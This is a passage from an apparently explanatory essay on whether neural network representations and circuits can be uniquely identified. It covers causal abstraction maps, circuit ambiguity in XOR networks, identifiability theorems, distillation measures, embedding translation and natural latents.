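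The same construction works for an algorithm that adds the numbers first. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have some vector for each answer, because the map performs the rest of the computation. Smith and colleagues' successful stitches from random clusters are similar.

#### Flexible maps in practice

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. For indirect-object identification, they tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models of four sizes almost perfectly even before training, when the models couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they violate its fifth assumption. Linear maps gave a near-perfect match only for a fully trained model.

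But the match failed when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen in training, so much of the flexible maps' success may have come from memorising names. Testing on new kinds of input is a good way to detect this, though the researchers have no general rule for how far a map must generalise.

#### Why not allow only linear maps?

The trick in the proof doesn't work with a linear map, because choosing where the map sends the ordinary activations usually determines where it sends the combinations. Grant's Model Alignment Search rules out the trick for the same reason, since it uses rotations, which are linear.

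Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that a network encodes each variable in its own set of directions. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps found the intermediate results much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible maps found them almost perfectly in all three. The third layer may encode the results non-linearly, or the flexible maps may have computed the results themselves. To tell which, we would need to know how the network encodes information, which is what the search was supposed to reveal.

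Linear maps are a sensible first choice because the next layer starts by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so it can most easily use linearly encoded information. But a network with several more layers can also decode information in other ways.

### Eighty-five circuits for one gate

Several matches can fit equally well even without very flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. Its main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates. When the search started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network perfectly under interventions, in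 a total of 159 different ways.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the kind of explanation they wanted. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the unit computes OR, and if we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. A feature that takes numerical values doesn't have this problem, since the unit computes x₁ + x₂. The number of circuits is harder to explain away, but a circuit that can do the task alone isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on.

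When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so tasks as small as XOR may exaggerate the number of competing explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

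The researchers point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control one network may not need a unique explanation. The ambiguity is more serious for someone comparing networks. Two people could choose different explanations of the same network and conclude that they had found two mechanisms, just as two SAEs trained with different seeds can produce two lists of features.

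### When equal outputs fix a representation

For a network's last representation, there are conditions under which only one match is possible. A language model ends by computing a vector f(x) for the text x so far and comparing it with a vector g(y) for each possible next token y:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked what follows if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text. Write f* and g* for the second model's vectors. For any two tokens y and y₀, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The sums cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms gives

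(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g\*(y) − g\*(y₀))·f\*(x)

If f(x) and f\*(x) have M coordinates, we can write this equation for M different tokens y. Let the differences on the left be the columns of a matrix L and those on the right the columns of L\*. Then

Lᵀf(x) = L\*ᵀf\*(x)

and if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = Af\*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L\*ᵀ

The same A works for every text, so the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The matrices can be invertible only if the differences point in M independent directions, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2 meets it easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but an image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer does not. The two models must have the same M, but their earlier layers can have completely different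 designs.

This also solves the symmetry problem for the last representation. We don't have to guess which token in one model corresponds to which in the other, and the tokens determine A. For any direction w,

w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f\*(x)

So for every feature we can read along a direction in the first model, there is a direction in the second that gives the same value for every text. If the second model's vectors span its whole space, there is only one such direction. However, the theorem doesn't identify which directions are features that the model uses, and it doesn't apply to earlier layers, where networks with the same outputs can compute them in different ways.

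### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Two networks trained separately almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Researchers usually measure the difference between probabilities p and q by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

which is zero when they are equal. Suppose two classifiers see the same photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
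| Second classifier | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The KL divergence is only about 0.005, because dogs and trucks have so little probability. But the first classifier assigns a dog 19 times the probability of a truck, and the second reverses that ratio. The proof by Roeder and colleagues depends on these ratios.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, use this to construct pairs of models with almost the same outputs and very different representations. They start with a model that arranges its classes in clusters, and build a second model with some of the clusters swapped. Each cluster still gets the right label, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. They then lengthen the vectors g(y), which makes both models more confident. In one example, as the length rises from 3 to 18, the KL divergence falls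 from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations stays at or below 0.001.

Something similar happened in two trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal.

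#### A stricter kind of closeness

In a second paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced KL divergence with a measure that gives unlikely outputs as much weight as likely ones. The logits are the numbers f(x)·g(y), shifted so that they average zero for each input. If d² is the average squared distance between the two models' logits, then

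average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. If the logits hardly vary along one direction, even a small d leaves room for a large difference in the representations.

A small KL divergence does limit d if every output has at least some minimum probability τ, but the limit is very loose:

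d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With τ = 0.0001 and a KL divergence of 0.001, this guarantees only that d² is below about 3,400.

The difference matters when developers train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues did this with pictures of birds, using a teacher whose representation also encoded attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds well, but linear classifiers could recover the attributes from their representations only slightly better than chance. These classifiers did far better on students trained to match the logits, even though those students classified the birds less accurately. A monitor for such an attribute might therefore work on one student and fail on another, and you couldn't tell this from how accurately the students classify birds.

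### Matching without shared inputs

The theorem matches representations through outputs that both models share, and earlier methods used shared inputs. When models share neither, we have to rely on the shape of the representation, as with the square. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tried this with embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a translator called vec2vec to turn one model's vectors into another's. They used the first model's vectors for a million passages and the second model's vectors for a million different passages, so the translator never saw both models' vectors for the same passage.

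Its training had four aims:

- A second network, which tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Passing a vector through the translator's shared internal space and back to its own model should also return the original.
- Passages should be about as similar to each other after translation as before.

A translator between two perfect squares could meet all four aims and still match every corner to the wrong one. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the real arrangement is too irregular to allow such mistakes.

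For each test passage, Jha and colleagues checked whether the translated vector was closer to the right vector than to any of the 8,191 others in its batch. Across pairs of five text models, it was 82–100% of the time. Some pairs were built on the same underlying network, so their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, while translated vectors still matched correctly at least 82% of the time.

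But a unique match can be hard to find. For these harder pairs, a standard algorithm that matches vectors by comparing distances within each set did only slightly better than chance. Vec2vec was unstable to train, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. When they stopped training it either to preserve similarities or to recover the original vector after a round trip, accuracy fell to zero for the pair they tested. Accuracy was 1% when they used 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, and 81% when they used 50,000.

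The results were also much less consistent further from the training data. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. So the shape of the space can be enough to determine a match between models with similar training, but not always. Like McCann's rotations, the translator matches whole spaces rather than individual features.

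### What survives every change of coordinates?

We could also allow all maps, rather than choosing among them, and see what is left. John Wentworth explores this idea in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*. He allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer, including the input, and asks which structures would remain.

Near any one input, the only structure that every reversible change of coordinates leaves unchanged is the number of independent directions of change that the layer passes on. For example, a layer might turn 512 numbers into 512 others but use only a 22-dimensional summary of them, in which case that number is 22.

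We find more invariants if we look at all the inputs together. Suppose a function has five possible inputs and gives one value to three of them and another value to the other two. Relabeling its inputs and outputs can't turn it into a function that gives one value to four inputs and another to the fifth. When there are finitely many inputs, relabeling preserves only the sizes of the level sets, the groups of inputs that share a value. When inputs are continuous, size no longer matters, because we can stretch a short line into a long one, but the shape of a level set still does. For example, we can't turn a circle into a line or a knot into an ordinary loop.

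This is close to Newman's conclusion that, without a specified relation, only the number of things is left. Invariance can't distinguish the feature x₁ − x₂ from x₁ + x₂, because a change of coordinates that reverses the sign of x₂ turns one into the other. Wentworth also thinks these structures aren't enough. Sparsity, for instance, should matter for interpreting networks, but if we can choose any coordinates, we can make every layer sparse. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries would give us a little less than half of what we need.

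Wentworth therefore looks for a reason to prefer some coordinates over others. The data could provide one. If we keep the pixels fixed, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ have different level sets, so we can tell them apart again. But he would rather not rely on what people know about the data, and thinks it more promising to rule out coordinates that would have to change completely after a small change to the weights. He doesn't develop this into a method in the post.

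### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have since worked on a different question: when must two models of the same data use the same hidden variable? Their answer involves natural latents. Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first and second thousand flips of a coin that may be biased. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
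- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. The result of the first flip doesn't meet the second condition, because we can't work it out from the later flips. The record of all 2,000 flips meets the first condition but not the second.

Now suppose two models assign the same probabilities to all the data, and one has a natural latent Λ and the other a natural latent Λ′. Fix the value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent. By redundancy, we can compute Λ′ from either one and always get the same result. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed, which means Λ′ is a function of Λ. The same argument works in the other direction, so each is a relabelling of the other. When the conditions hold only approximately, as they do for the coin,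 the conclusion also holds only approximately.

This result doesn't depend on how the models compute their outputs, unlike the theorem about last representations. But it applies only to what several parts of the data have in common, which excludes a fact that appears in a single sentence of a long text, however important it is. A natural latent is also a property of the data as modelled, so researchers still have to check whether a network encodes it.

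The result also does not separate a natural latent into individual features. Suppose the two halves of a text share only a language and a topic, and we can recognise both from either half. The natural latent is then the combination of language and topic, and a single code number for each combination would represent it equally well. To find a separate feature for language, a researcher would still have to change the language while keeping the topic the same.
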